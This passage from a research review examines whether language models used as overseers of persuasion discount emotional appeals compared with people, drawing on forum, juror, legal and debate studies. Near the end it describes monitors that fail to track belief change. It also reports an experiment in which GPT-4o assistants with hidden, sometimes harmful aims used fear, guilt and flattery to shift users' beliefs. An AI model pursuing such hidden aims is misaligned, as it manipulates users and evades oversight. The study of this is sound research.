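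Under the observer prompt, acceptance fell for every type of appeal. It dropped by 23.5 to 26 percentage points for replies that included logos and by 13.9 to 19.7 points for replies without it. These drops imply that the observer prompt reduced the discount on purely emotional replies, measured in percentage points, from a range of 18–26 to about 6–23.

This is partly arithmetic, because a rate that starts at 24% can't fall by 25 points. The drops imply that models acting as observers judged only about 5% to 10% of purely emotional replies persuasive, compared with 24% to 27% of purely logical ones. The discount therefore grew in relative terms. The models had found emotional replies persuasive half as often as logical ones, but as observers they found them persuasive only 17% to 43% as often.

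The low starting point doesn't fully explain the smaller drop. Replies that combined pathos and ethos started at almost the same rate as purely logical replies, yet their rate fell by fewer points. But that group is small, with at most about 85 replies.

The observer prompt left the order of the appeals largely unchanged, with purely emotional replies still last and replies with all three appeals still first. An overseer that ranks messages by likely effect would therefore make similar choices under either prompt, but one that flags every message it expects to change someone's mind would behave very differently. Under the observer prompt, it would miss most of the successful replies of both kinds.

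### How reliable are the labels?

GPT-5.1 labelled the appeals each reply used. Chen and colleagues chose it because it was not one of the eight models in the test. To check its labels, they had a second model, GLM-5.2, label all the replies again, and the two models agreed closely (kappa = 0.817). Two members of the research team also labelled a random sample of 100 replies. GPT-5.1's kappa was 0.570 with one of them and 0.735 with the other, compared with 0.66 between the two people.

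These figures are reasonable for the data as a whole. But a random sample of 100 would contain only about one purely emotional reply, so the human check gives almost no information about the group that produced the discount. That group has only 60 replies, so mislabelling a handful could noticeably change the result.

A more serious problem is that a reply counts as purely emotional only if GPT-5.1 finds no logos in it. Suppose a poster argues from everyday experience in a way that people find sensible but models don't classify as an argument. GPT-5.1 might label the reply as pathos alone, and the other models might then rate it unpersuasive for the same reason. A disagreement about what counts as a reason would then look like a discount on emotion. GLM-5.2's agreement doesn't rule this out, since both labellers are language models. Having people label the 60 replies and a similar number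 of purely logical ones would be an inexpensive test.

The definition of pathos is also broad. Chen and colleagues adapted it from Hidey, Musi and colleagues, who included topics the audience can identify with. One of their examples is the advice to buy comfortable furniture because the feeling of being at home is unforgettable. That is very different from a message meant to frighten someone or make them feel guilty, and the published rates don't separate the two.

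### A forum that rewards reasoning

ChangeMyView is an unusual place to study emotional persuasion. Tan and colleagues describe its rules, which require posters to explain their views in at least 500 characters and to be open to changing them. Anyone who awards a delta must say how and why their view changed, and moderators discourage replies that offer no real argument. Someone moved by a sad story who couldn't explain why it mattered would have trouble following these rules.

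The most successful users seem to have adapted to them. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* found that the forum's top persuaders were more likely than equally active users to support claims with outside evidence. Nabhani, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2025) found that highly persuasive users told fewer stories, and that storytelling had no consistent link with success.

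Emotional messages may therefore work better on people in other settings, such as a fundraising appeal or a conversation with a companion chatbot. If so, and if models judged the messages as they did here, the discount would be larger than on the forum. But models might judge those messages differently, for instance because a fundraising letter doesn't look like a contribution to a debate. Chen and colleagues' results don't show which would happen.

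Deltas are an imperfect record of persuasion. Chen and colleagues looked only at deltas for the opening reply, so some replies that count as failures may have changed the poster's mind later in the same discussion. A delta can also mark either a small concession or a complete reversal, but the prompts required at least a "substantial adjustment", so a model that followed them strictly would reject some replies that had earned deltas for smaller changes. Both problems should reduce agreement for every kind of appeal. They would distort the discount only if they affected emotional replies more than others, which could happen, for example, if emotional replies tended to win small concessions.

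Finally, the discussions are more than ten years old and have been public for most of that time, so the models' training data may include some of them, along with the deltas. If so, it doesn't seem to have helped much, since the models rarely matched the posters' decisions. The discussions' age could also matter because an argument that surprised a Reddit user in 2014 may appear many times in the training data of a model built years later.

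## Does the discount appear in other tests?

The models in the ChangeMyView comparison may have marked down purely emotional replies because they lacked reasons rather than because they were emotional. Testing this requires an experiment that changes how emotional an argument is while keeping its reasons the same.

### The same argument with more or less emotion

Chen and Eger used 250 sets of arguments in English and German. Each set began with two texts that took the same side on the same topic, one likely to stir emotion and one not. For example, two speakers in the British parliament supported a bill to make pet abduction a separate crime. One said it was an insult to owners that the law treated a stolen pet like a stolen phone. The other gave figures, including more than 12,000 dog thefts between 2018 and 2022.

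GPT-4o then rewrote the emotional text to be less emotional and the unemotional text to be more emotional. Readers compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals and rated the similarity of their content 4.5 out of 5 on average.

Five people judged each set. They compared the two original texts, as well as three pairs that included one or both rewrites, and said which text in each pair was more convincing or that they were equal. If a reader preferred the complaint about the law to the figures but switched to the figures once GPT-4o had taken the emotion out of the complaint, emotion was helping the complaint. If a reader who preferred the figures switched to the toned-down complaint, emotion was hurting it. Chen and Eger never had people compare a text with its own rewrite, because readers might then have answered based on whether they believed emotion should count.

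Changing the emotion made no difference to people's choices in about 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset. In the other cases, whether emotion helped or hurt depended on where the arguments came from. In three datasets of parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by 8 percentage points on average. In arguments from an online debate portal, it helped and hurt about equally often, each in roughly 18% of cases. In a German dataset of short texts defending statements such as "sharks can get cancer", it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%.

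The shark example suggests why. The original text explained that mutated cells cause cancer and that other fish get it too. The emotional version called sharks the kings of the oceans and the disease cruel, which did nothing to support the claim. In this dataset, readers' ratings of emotional strength rose from 0.08 to 0.76 (on a scale from −1 to 1) when GPT-4o added emotion, but fell only from −0.38 to −0.46 when it removed emotion. The negative result therefore mostly concerns emotion that GPT-4o added to factual explanations.

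Chen and Eger gave the same comparisons to 11 models, and on average the models responded much as people did. Emotion left their choices unchanged in roughly 48% to 68% of cases. It helped more often than it hurt for every model except Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

This counts against a uniform discount, one that every model applies to every kind of emotional message. Averaged over the five datasets, emotion helped with people only about 2 percentage points more often than it hurt. If a model's average discount were larger than that, emotion would hurt with that model more often than it helped, and this happened with only one of the 11. The human average could easily be off by a few points, though. The models' averages also combine all five datasets, so a model could discount emotion in parliamentary speeches and favor it more than people do in other datasets.

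The models did much worse at matching people on individual arguments. Chen and Eger checked whether emotion had the same effect (helped, hurt or made no difference) in each model's answers as in the readers' majority answers. They used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three possible answers, so random guessing scores about 0.33. Even with its best prompt, each model scored only between 0.31 and 0.45. When picking the more convincing text or calling a tie, the models scored between 0.27 and 0.49.

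People often disagreed with each other too. All five readers gave the same answer about convincingness in only 10% of comparisons, and at least three agreed in 78%. The effect of emotion is the difference between two of these majority answers, so it is even noisier. A model that overestimated the effect about as often as it underestimated it would get scores this low without discounting emotion overall. But an overseer built on one of these models would poorly predict how people respond to a particular emotional message, even if its average over hundreds of messages looked right.

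The wording of the prompt also mattered for some models. One of Chen and Eger's three prompts included a sample answer that praised one argument for its statistics and faulted the other for logical fallacies. With that prompt, emotion hurt more often than it helped for GPT-3.5-turbo and for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model. Most other models gave similar results with all three prompts, including the one whose sample answer said that an argument had evoked empathy. So a brief mention of fallacies in a sample answer can lead a weak model to judge emotional arguments less favorably.

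All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But age alone can't explain why these results differ from the ChangeMyView comparison's, because GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B were tested in both. A more likely reason is that Chen and Eger's rewrites kept the original reasons, while the purely emotional forum replies had few or none. Models may discount emotion when it replaces an argument and treat it much as people do when it accompanies one.

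### Pleas from defendants

Unlike readers who only choose the more convincing text, jurors have to decide what happens to someone, often after hearing that person plead for sympathy. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models act as jurors in JuryBench, a benchmark of 500 invented US criminal cases.

GPT-5.4 wrote the cases so that guilt was debatable, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. GPT-5.4 also wrote statements of about 15 sentences in which defendants tried to win an acquittal. Each model played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and political leanings, and gave verdicts with and without the defendant's statement. The models gave 432,000 verdicts in total. An expert scored the severity of each possible verdict from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the gravest crimes.

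Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same after the statement, depending on the model. Fifteen of the 20 models became harsher on average and five became more lenient. The average changes were small, from 0.55 points more lenient for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3.

Both people and most models treated defendants more severely when they pleaded for mercy, so the models' results look like a discount only without the human comparison. Wu had 12 Americans without legal training judge 25 of the cases, first without the statement and then with it. The table compares them with the models on those cases. The row for all 20 models is a simple average of their published results.

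| | Verdict became more lenient | Verdict became harsher | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.3% | 16.5% | 0.29 harsher |
| All 20 models | 11.4% | 14.6% | 0.34 harsher |
| Gemini 3 Flash (most lenient) | 16.2% | 5.5% | 0.50 more lenient |
| Qwen3 (harshest) | 11.0% | 21.7% | 0.92 harsher |

The average model reacted to the statements almost exactly as people did, though 12 models became harsher than people did and eight less harsh. Twelve people are too few to represent juries in general, and giving their second verdict straight after the first may have made them reluctant to change it. Even so, the comparison gives no sign that models as a group discount a defendant's plea.

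The statements contain arguments as well as emotion, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of emotion. In one case, a woman charged with concealing a murder weapon said she had been trying to protect her family from retaliation. A juror played by Gemini 3 Flash had found her guilty without the statement, but acquitted her with it, accepting her explanation as a defence. Her explanation may arouse sympathy, but it is also a legal reason to acquit. The human jurors who became more lenient most often said they had recognised such a justification, and sometimes that they also felt empathy for the defendant. Those who became harsher most often took remorse as a sign of guilt.

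Wu had the lawyer rate each statement from 1 to 5 for emotional force and for remorse, then estimated how each rating was related to the change in severity. People's verdicts were about 0.17 points more lenient for each standard deviation increase in emotional force, and about 0.17 points harsher for each standard deviation increase in remorse. A modest majority of the models were also more lenient after more emotional statements, but others, including Claude Haiku 4.5, were harsher, so those models may discount emotion here. These estimates don't prove that emotion caused the leniency, because a defendant who describes a terrifying attack is also giving grounds for self-defence.

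The results for emotion without remorse are less favourable. In a fuller analysis that let the effect of one rating depend on another, statements with both strong emotion and strong remorse tended to receive more lenient verdicts. The estimate for emotion alone pointed towards harsher verdicts in 17 of the 20 models and was statistically significant in eight. This seems consistent with the poor results of purely emotional replies on the forum. But the estimate assumes a remorse rating of zero, which is outside the 1-to-5 scale, and Wu has no matching figures for people.

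The juror's assigned persona mattered more than either rating. Most models were more lenient when the defendant's background suited the juror's political leanings. So an overseer that has to predict an audience's reaction may need to know more about the audience than about the message's emotional tone.

In the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran gave to GPT-4o, by contrast, federal judges were much kinder than the model to a sympathetic defendant. That defendant was sympathetic because of facts about what he had done after the war. JuryBench's defendants speak in their own defence, and some of the human jurors said the statements sounded like a performance. People may also discount emotion when the person expressing it has something to gain, in which case a model that discounts it would differ less from them.

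### When the better advocate wins

A model can also respond to how well someone argues, whether or not the argument is emotional. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* measured this with 15 real court appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model set-ups, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then decided the cases after reading one argument from each side.

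The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge, compared with about 50% if advocate quality made no difference. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 90% of the time.

The researchers then looked for signs that legal content, rather than rhetoric, was responsible. They had an advocate argue against a copy of itself and gave only one of the two a summary of the real case's arguments. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Content therefore made some difference. Presentation may account for much of the rest, although a strong advocate may have thought of the real arguments without help.

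The researchers didn't vary emotion, so these results don't test emotional appeals. Good presentation in a legal argument could mean clarity or a sensible order of points. But the results make it unlikely that models judge only the logic of a case and ignore how it is presented.

The human judgments were also a weak benchmark. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, for a kappa of 0.116, so no model could agree closely with both of them. Both graduates chose GPT-5.1's arguments more often than any other advocate's, as the model judges did. But the model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive advocate, and neither graduate ranked it last.

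Models can also be inconsistent with themselves. When the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, the share of decisions that changed ranged from 11% for the best models to 58% for a small model with minimal reasoning. This inconsistency can partly explain poor agreement with people in any test where a model chooses between two texts, including Chen and Eger's.

### Good rankings and poor verdicts

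Some tests make models look much better at judging persuasion than the ChangeMyView comparison did. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, on real conversations from the same forum. The judge scored each conversation from 1 to 9 for its effect on the poster, and the researchers compared these scores with the deltas the posters had awarded.

The result is an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the judge gave a randomly chosen successful conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. DeepSeek-v3.2 reached 96%.

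A model can rank messages well and still give poor yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose it gives three successful replies scores of 4, 4 and 3, and three failed replies scores of 2, 2 and 1. Every successful reply scores higher than every failed one, so the AUC is 100%. But if only a score of 5 or more counts as "persuasive", the model rejects all six replies, so half its verdicts are wrong and its kappa is zero. Lowering the cut-off to 3 would make every verdict correct.

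A badly placed cut-off probably explains some but not all of the low agreement in the ChangeMyView comparison. MiniMax-M2.5 accepted about the right share of replies but was right only 56.5% of the time, so it must have ranked many failed replies above successful ones.

The larger difference is that Han and colleagues' judge read the whole conversation and was instructed to rate the effect by analysing the poster's own replies. A poster who has changed their mind usually says so. The 96% therefore shows that the judge can recognise persuasion after it has happened, which is much easier than predicting it from the message.

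Two other figures come closer to measuring prediction. The judge scored the quality of the persuader's side of the conversation, and was told not to rely mainly on whether the poster had changed their mind. Those scores had an AUC of 76.6%, although the judge could still see the poster's replies. In another test, Han and colleagues removed the poster's last reply and had a model write a substitute. The AUC for effect fell to 66.9%, or 60.5% when that model had no description of the poster.

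These last two figures are close to the forum results. If the scores for successful and failed conversations follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 60.5% to 66.9% corresponds to an accuracy of about 57% to 62% at the best cut-off. The models in the ChangeMyView comparison were 54% to 59% accurate.

Han and colleagues didn't separate emotional messages from others, so their judge could discount emotional messages and still have a high overall AUC. In another of their tests, which is slightly more informative about emotion, the same judge rated the quality of answers to 90 people seeking counselling, using criteria that included empathy. Its scores had an AUC of 78% against experts' ratings. This suggests that a model can give credit for emotional support when its instructions call for it.

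### Lower scores that have nothing to do with emotion

Debate speeches are a real example of good ranking with poor agreement. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 opening speeches of about 600 words each. Fifteen people had rated each one from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. Twenty-three models then rated the speeches in the same way.

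The larger models generally ranked the speeches much as people did but gave them lower scores. Which model looks better can therefore depend on the measure of agreement. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa with human raters than Llama-3.1-70B because its scores were spread more like theirs, but it did worse at ranking the speeches.

The low scores went mostly to certain speeches. Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, close to the human rating. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a primitive language model from 2019, about 1.5, nearly two points lower than people did. If the GPT-2 speeches replace the emotional messages in the formula for D, and the experts' speeches replace the comparison messages, the result is a "discount" of nearly two points on a five-point scale that need not have anything to do with emotion.

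Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that capable judges exaggerate the difference between strong and weak texts. Averaging 15 human ratings also smooths out extreme opinions, which doesn't happen with a single model's score. Five of the strongest judges rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those by human experts, so the models weren't simply marking down machine-written text. No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, so it isn't clear whether an audience would agree.

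A judge that exaggerates differences in quality could appear to discount emotion if the emotional messages in a test are weaker in other ways, such as being vague or badly organised. This may have contributed to the discount on purely emotional forum replies. Comparing emotional and unemotional messages that people find equally persuasive would help to rule this out. If a model still rated the emotional ones lower, it could not be because the model exaggerates differences that people see.

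A judge that gives low scores can still be influenced. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasive wording can raise the score a judge gives.

Only the first two of the five main studies in the table measured the effect of emotion, and neither found a discount in all models.

| Study | What the models did | Human yardstick | Direction of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
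| Chen and Eger | Chose the more convincing of two texts | Five readers for each pair | Emotion helped more often than it hurt for 10 of 11 models, and slightly more often for people |
| Wu | Gave verdicts as jurors | 12 lay people on 25 of the 500 cases | 15 of 20 models became harsher after a plea, and so did people |
| *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* | Decided appeals after reading both sides | Two law graduates, who rarely agreed beyond chance | Stronger advocates won more often; emotion not measured |
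| Han and colleagues | Scored forum conversations for their effect | Deltas awarded by posters | Successful conversations scored higher; emotion not measured |
| Sternlicht and colleagues | Rated debate speeches from 1 to 5 | 15 raters for each speech | Similar order but lower scores from larger models; emotion not measured |

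## Why might a model discount emotion, and is that a fault?

Models gave low marks to forum replies that relied on emotion alone, but most of them treated emotional rewrites of an argument much as people did. An explanation of the discount should therefore account for why it appears in some tests and not in others. The cause might be the models' training text, a preference for neutral prose, a tendency to confuse agreement with persuasiveness, or general caution about predicting that people will be persuaded. Researchers have found signs of the last three, but nobody seems to have shown that any of the four causes models to discount emotion.

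### Lessons from the training data

Textbooks and websites on critical thinking often list "appeal to emotion" among the fallacies, and a model trained on many such lists may treat a moving story as a mistake in reasoning. This would fit the test results, since an emotional reply with no other argument looks more like the textbook fallacy than an emotional rewrite that keeps its reasons. In Chen and Eger's experiment, a sample answer that mentioned fallacies made two weak models less favourable to emotional arguments. Training two copies of a model on the same text, one with the lists and one without, would test the explanation directly.

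Written records may also leave out the influence of emotion. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment were kinder to the sympathetic defendant, but Posner and Saran report that none of them mentioned sympathy when explaining their decisions. Posner and Saran therefore doubt that training a model on published court opinions would teach it to consider sympathy. Similarly, ChangeMyView posters have to explain why they changed their minds, and a model trained on their explanations would learn the reasons they give, which may differ from what moved them.

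### A preference for neutral prose

After a model has learned from this text, developers train it further to be a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. They usually want assistants to be calm and polite, so post-training may lead models to prefer neutral writing, and that preference might affect how they judge what people write.

Models seem to tone down emotion in some of their own writing. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, gave four models 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit comments about climate change. The models either continued each post as if they were its author or replied to it. A separate program labelled each text as neutral or as showing one of six emotions. When Gemma, a Google model, continued angry Reddit comments, only 34% of its continuations were angry. More than half of its replies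 to emotional comments were neutral. The other models also shifted towards neutral.

The continuations are better evidence than the replies, because a person might also answer an angry comment calmly. But the results for negative emotions are not entirely consistent. Xu and colleagues found that the models' texts generally scored lower for anger than the original posts, but also reported that anger and fear increased in most cases. They couldn't tell whether the changes came from the original training data, post-training or the context.

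Other studies differ on how neutral models' writing is. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) put more than 100 questions to GPT-4 in neutral, positive and negative tones, and found that even the negative versions rarely got negative answers. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models editing people's essays increased positive wording by 37% to 54% and negative wording by 24% to 38%. People's own edits typically changed either by less than 5%.

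A model may also write in one style and prefer another when it judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested judging with 150 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten the answers in cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones. One angry answer to a simple price calculation began, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?"

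Eight of the judges were typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. A typical one picked the better answer 99% of the time with the original answers, but 42% of the time when the better answer was emotional. Tone also biased five LLM judges from 2026, at least as strongly as it biased two judges from 2024. The two kinds of judge changed their verdicts on largely the same questions, so the LLM judges were probably marking emotional answers down too.

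This result doesn't establish an emotional discount, because no people judged the rewrites. Someone who wants help with arithmetic would probably also prefer an answer that doesn't insult them. The rewriting may also have reduced the clarity that made the better answers better. Some rewrites changed nearly every LLM judge's verdict and others changed almost none, so the judges weren't simply reacting to the presence of emotion.

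Models may also mark down emotion in a maths answer but not in an argument. On ChangeMyView, emotional vocabulary had practically no effect on their verdicts, so a preference for neutral prose probably doesn't explain why they discount emotional appeals there.

### Mistaking agreement for persuasiveness

A model may rate a message as persuasive because the conclusion matches the model's prior beliefs. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of opposing one-sentence claims that offered no evidence. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 out of 7 for persuasiveness and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. People gave both claims a 1.

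These claims come from a collection of 27,756 arguments on matters of opinion, misinformation and harmful claims. All 15 models that Zahraei and colleagues tested gave higher scores to assertions that matched their training. GPT-4o-mini's average gap between harmful claims and their negations was about 1.6 points. The largest average gap for any model was 3.4 points, on misinformation. Telling models to judge only the rhetoric didn't remove the gap for either kind of claim. In 88% of the cases where a model gave a bare assertion a high score, it wrote in its explanation that the claim lacked evidence.

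A model might sensibly favour true claims if they usually persuade people better. To rule this out, the researchers invented Dr Soriel Anvik and trained copies of OLMo-3 7B, a small open model, on documents about him. After training on 1,002 documents praising him, the model raised its score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" from 1 to 6 and cut its score for a strong argument against him from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect.

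Those are some of the most dramatic examples, and the average shifts were between about 1 and 1.7 points. The training was also unusually intensive, as the model went through the critical documents 500 times. But the person doesn't exist, so the model can't have been responding to the truth about them. The experiment therefore shows that training a model to believe something can change how persuasive it finds arguments on that subject.

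Zahraei and colleagues also compared versions of another open model, Tulu 3, from different stages of post-training. The bias was already present after training on example answers, when the average gap for misinformation was 2.4 points. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers increased the gap to 3.3 points, and it was 3.1 points in the final version.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found a related problem when models mark answers to factual questions. The models' scores became unreliable when the reference answer they were supposed to use contradicted what they had learned in training.

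None of these experiments varied emotion, but this bias could look like an emotional discount. Suppose a model accepts 60% of messages whose conclusions it agrees with and 30% of the others, whether or not they are emotional, while people accept 45% of every kind. If the model agrees with 20% of the emotional messages and 80% of the factual ones, it will accept:

- Emotional messages: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%
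- Factual messages: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

The discount is then (45 − 45) − (36 − 54) = 18 points, even though the model pays no attention to emotion.

This may have happened to some extent on ChangeMyView. There were so few purely emotional replies that their topics could differ from those of the purely logical ones, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the models agreed with the posts. Zahraei and colleagues also tested false or harmful claims, on which models are likely to have firm views, so the gaps they found might be smaller for everyday disagreements.

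### Caution about predicting persuasion

Models may also be reluctant to predict that anyone will be persuaded. As observers, all the models in the ChangeMyView comparison leaned toward predicting no persuasion. But caution that lowers every prediction by the same number of points can't explain a discount specific to emotional appeals.

A cautious model might instead predict much the same result for every message. Rather than have GPT-4o decide the appeal itself, Posner and Saran had it predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the war crimes conviction. It predicted 18 in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth. When the earlier ruling favoured upholding the conviction, all the real judges upheld it for the unsympathetic defendant, but only about 40% did so for the sympathetic one. GPT-4o predicted 72% for both. Posner and Saran suggest it may have relied on the fact that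 appeal courts usually uphold decisions.

If a model makes the same prediction for emotional and comparison messages, its own gap is zero and the discount equals the human gap:

D = h_E − h_C

For those two versions of the appeal, D is about 60 percentage points, though few judges saw each version. On ChangeMyView, purely emotional replies did about as well with people as purely logical ones, or up to 7 points worse. A model that made the same prediction for every reply would therefore have shown no discount there, so this kind of caution can't explain the best evidence for a discount.

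### How to tell the explanations apart

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying a message's emotion independently of whether the model agrees with its conclusion. Researchers would ask a model whether it agrees with each of several hundred claims, then choose equal numbers that it agrees and disagrees with. For each chosen claim, they would write a plain argument and two emotional versions with the same evidence.

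One version would add an emotional appeal in calm words. An argument for a lower speed limit near a school might add, "A car killed a seven-year-old here in March, and her mother still walks past the spot every morning." The other would use heated words, such as "Reckless drivers are terrorising our children." A second plain version would measure the effect of rewording alone.

The model would rate each message as an argument and, separately, predict its effect on readers. People would state their views before and after reading one of the versions. The explanations predict different results:

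| Possible cause | What the model would mark down more than people do |
|---|---|
| Lists of fallacies | Emotional appeals, even in calm words and for claims it accepts |
| Preference for neutral prose | Heated wording, even around good evidence |
| Confusing agreement with persuasiveness | Arguments for claims it rejects, emotional or not |
| Caution | Predicted effects of every kind of message, but not ratings of arguments |

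There may be more than one cause, in which case the results would combine these patterns. Repeating the experiment on the same model before and after post-training would show when each tendency appeared.

### Should emotion count?

Whether discounting emotion is a fault depends partly on whether emotion can be a good reason for anything. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* supports both answers. Near the beginning, he compares stirring up a juror's anger, envy or pity to bending a ruler before using it. On this view, a judge of truth should ignore emotion because it distracts from the evidence. The experiment with rewritten fallacies gives this view some support, since readers noticed fewer faulty arguments when the wording was emotional.

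Later in the same work, Aristotle describes emotions as responses to how a situation appears. Pity, for example, is pain at the sight of someone suffering harm they don't deserve. It is misplaced if the person isn't suffering or deserves the harm, but otherwise it can be an accurate response to the facts.

In a 1992 book on emotion in argument, the philosopher Douglas Walton argued that appeals to pity, fear and popular feeling are not always fallacies. They can be reasonable when the emotion is relevant to the question, but not when it is irrelevant or replaces needed evidence. A patient's suffering is a good reason to give blood, but it isn't evidence that giving blood is safe. Even a relevant emotion can mislead people about quantities, since a story about one patient may distract them from a larger number of others.

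Philosophers generally explain what makes manipulation wrong by how it influences people, though people often associate it with emotional appeals. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes three main accounts. One treats manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. Another treats it as trickery that gives people false beliefs, bad reasons or feelings that don't fit the situation. The third treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging or threatening to end a friendship.

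Noggle points out that if every non-rational influence were manipulative, then graphic warnings about smoking would be manipulative, and so would asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behaviour. A guilt trip counts as trickery when the guilt is undeserved or excessive, but making someone feel guilty about a serious wrong may not be manipulative. An unemotional message can also manipulate people through a selective use of accurate facts.

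Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition, and some think no definition can cover every case. But an overseer using any of these accounts would need to know more than how emotional a message is. For instance, it would help to know whether the father and daughter in the blood donation appeal are real.

Some discount may be an advantage in an overseer that judges arguments. If people are swayed by emotion that has no bearing on the conclusion, the overseer should give that emotion less weight than they do. The discount becomes a fault if it extends to relevant emotion or to good evidence expressed in heated language.

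An overseer that forecasts effects has to count everything that moves people, including things that shouldn't, so discounting emotional appeals makes its forecasts worse. Better instructions may not fix the problem. In another version of their experiment, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and told it to take sympathy into account. The model often mentioned the defendant's later work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant, and it was no more lenient toward the sympathetic defendant than toward the unsympathetic one. Its decisions came slightly closer to the judges' overall, but only because it stopped following the earlier ruling.

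## Can an overseer that spots manipulative language tell whether people are moved?

A monitor can recognise a guilt trip from the text alone, but whether the guilt trip stops a customer from cancelling also depends on the customer. A monitor could therefore be good at spotting emotional tactics and still underestimate their effect on people.

### Recognising an emotional tactic

Models seem to recognise emotional language fairly well on average, but less reliably in single messages. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues had 13 models write pairs of persuasive texts, one aimed at a woman and one at a man (*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, 2026). GPT-4o compared the texts in each pair on 19 features, including pathos, and usually found more pathos in those aimed at women. A second judge model gave similar results. People who read pairs written by Llama 3.3, one of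 the 13 models, also more often picked the text aimed at a woman as the warmer or more emotional one.

People were asked about emotion together with warmth, care and togetherness, so their answers didn't test the judge's pathos labels separately. They also disagreed a lot about individual pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was as low as 0.09. Many single messages may therefore have no settled human answer for a judge to match.

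Labelling manipulation is harder still, because the judge has to decide whether an emotional appeal is unfair. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an LLM judge to look for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). They count something as an appeal to fear only if the speaker exaggerates or invents a danger, which is often impossible to tell from the message.

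The judge matched outside experts' labels on 95% of clear examples. On a harder set of mostly borderline replies, it matched lay raters' labels only 57% of the time. Experts who reviewed a few of the hard replies agreed slightly with the judge (an alpha of 0.15) and not at all with the lay raters (−0.05), so some of the judge's apparent errors may be the raters' mistakes.

### Conversations with a hidden aim

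In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether manipulation detectors can tell how much people's beliefs change. Their dataset, PUPPET, covers 1,035 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. They rated the statement again after five to ten exchanges with an assistant built on GPT-4o.

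The researchers randomly assigned each person one of six versions of the assistant. Two gave balanced advice. The other four had a hidden aim that was either meant to benefit the user or harmful, such as making the user more dependent on the assistant. Three of the six versions tailored their replies to a profile of the person.

Before each reply, an assistant with a hidden aim received three randomly chosen tactics and could use one of them or none. One of the three always appealed to emotion, such as by using fear, guilt or flattery. The others exploited social pressure or people's habits of attention, for instance by presenting one option as the default.

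People's ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, counting changes in both directions. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that someone would move towards the harmful belief. A smaller repeat with 115 people and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced almost the same average change. People gave their second rating soon after the conversation, so the change may not have lasted.

Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from earlier research on manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion. The table shows how closely each of the nine scores tracked the size of the belief change.

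| What GPT-4o scored | Correlation with size of belief change |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness | 0.137 |
| Any unethical persuasion strategy | −0.023 |
| Truthfulness | 0.004 |
| Authenticity | −0.049 |
| Fairness | 0.018 |
| Average of truthfulness, authenticity and fairness | −0.021 |
| Deception (AI-LieDar) | 0.007 |
| Manipulation, using a courtroom detector (CLAIM) | 0.039 |
| Manipulation, using a film-dialogue detector (MentalManip) | −0.022 |

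With this many people, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond about 0.06 in either direction. Only the persuasiveness score had a larger correlation with belief change, and it accounts for about 2% of the variation. The sample is large enough to rule out more than a weak link between belief change and the other eight scores.

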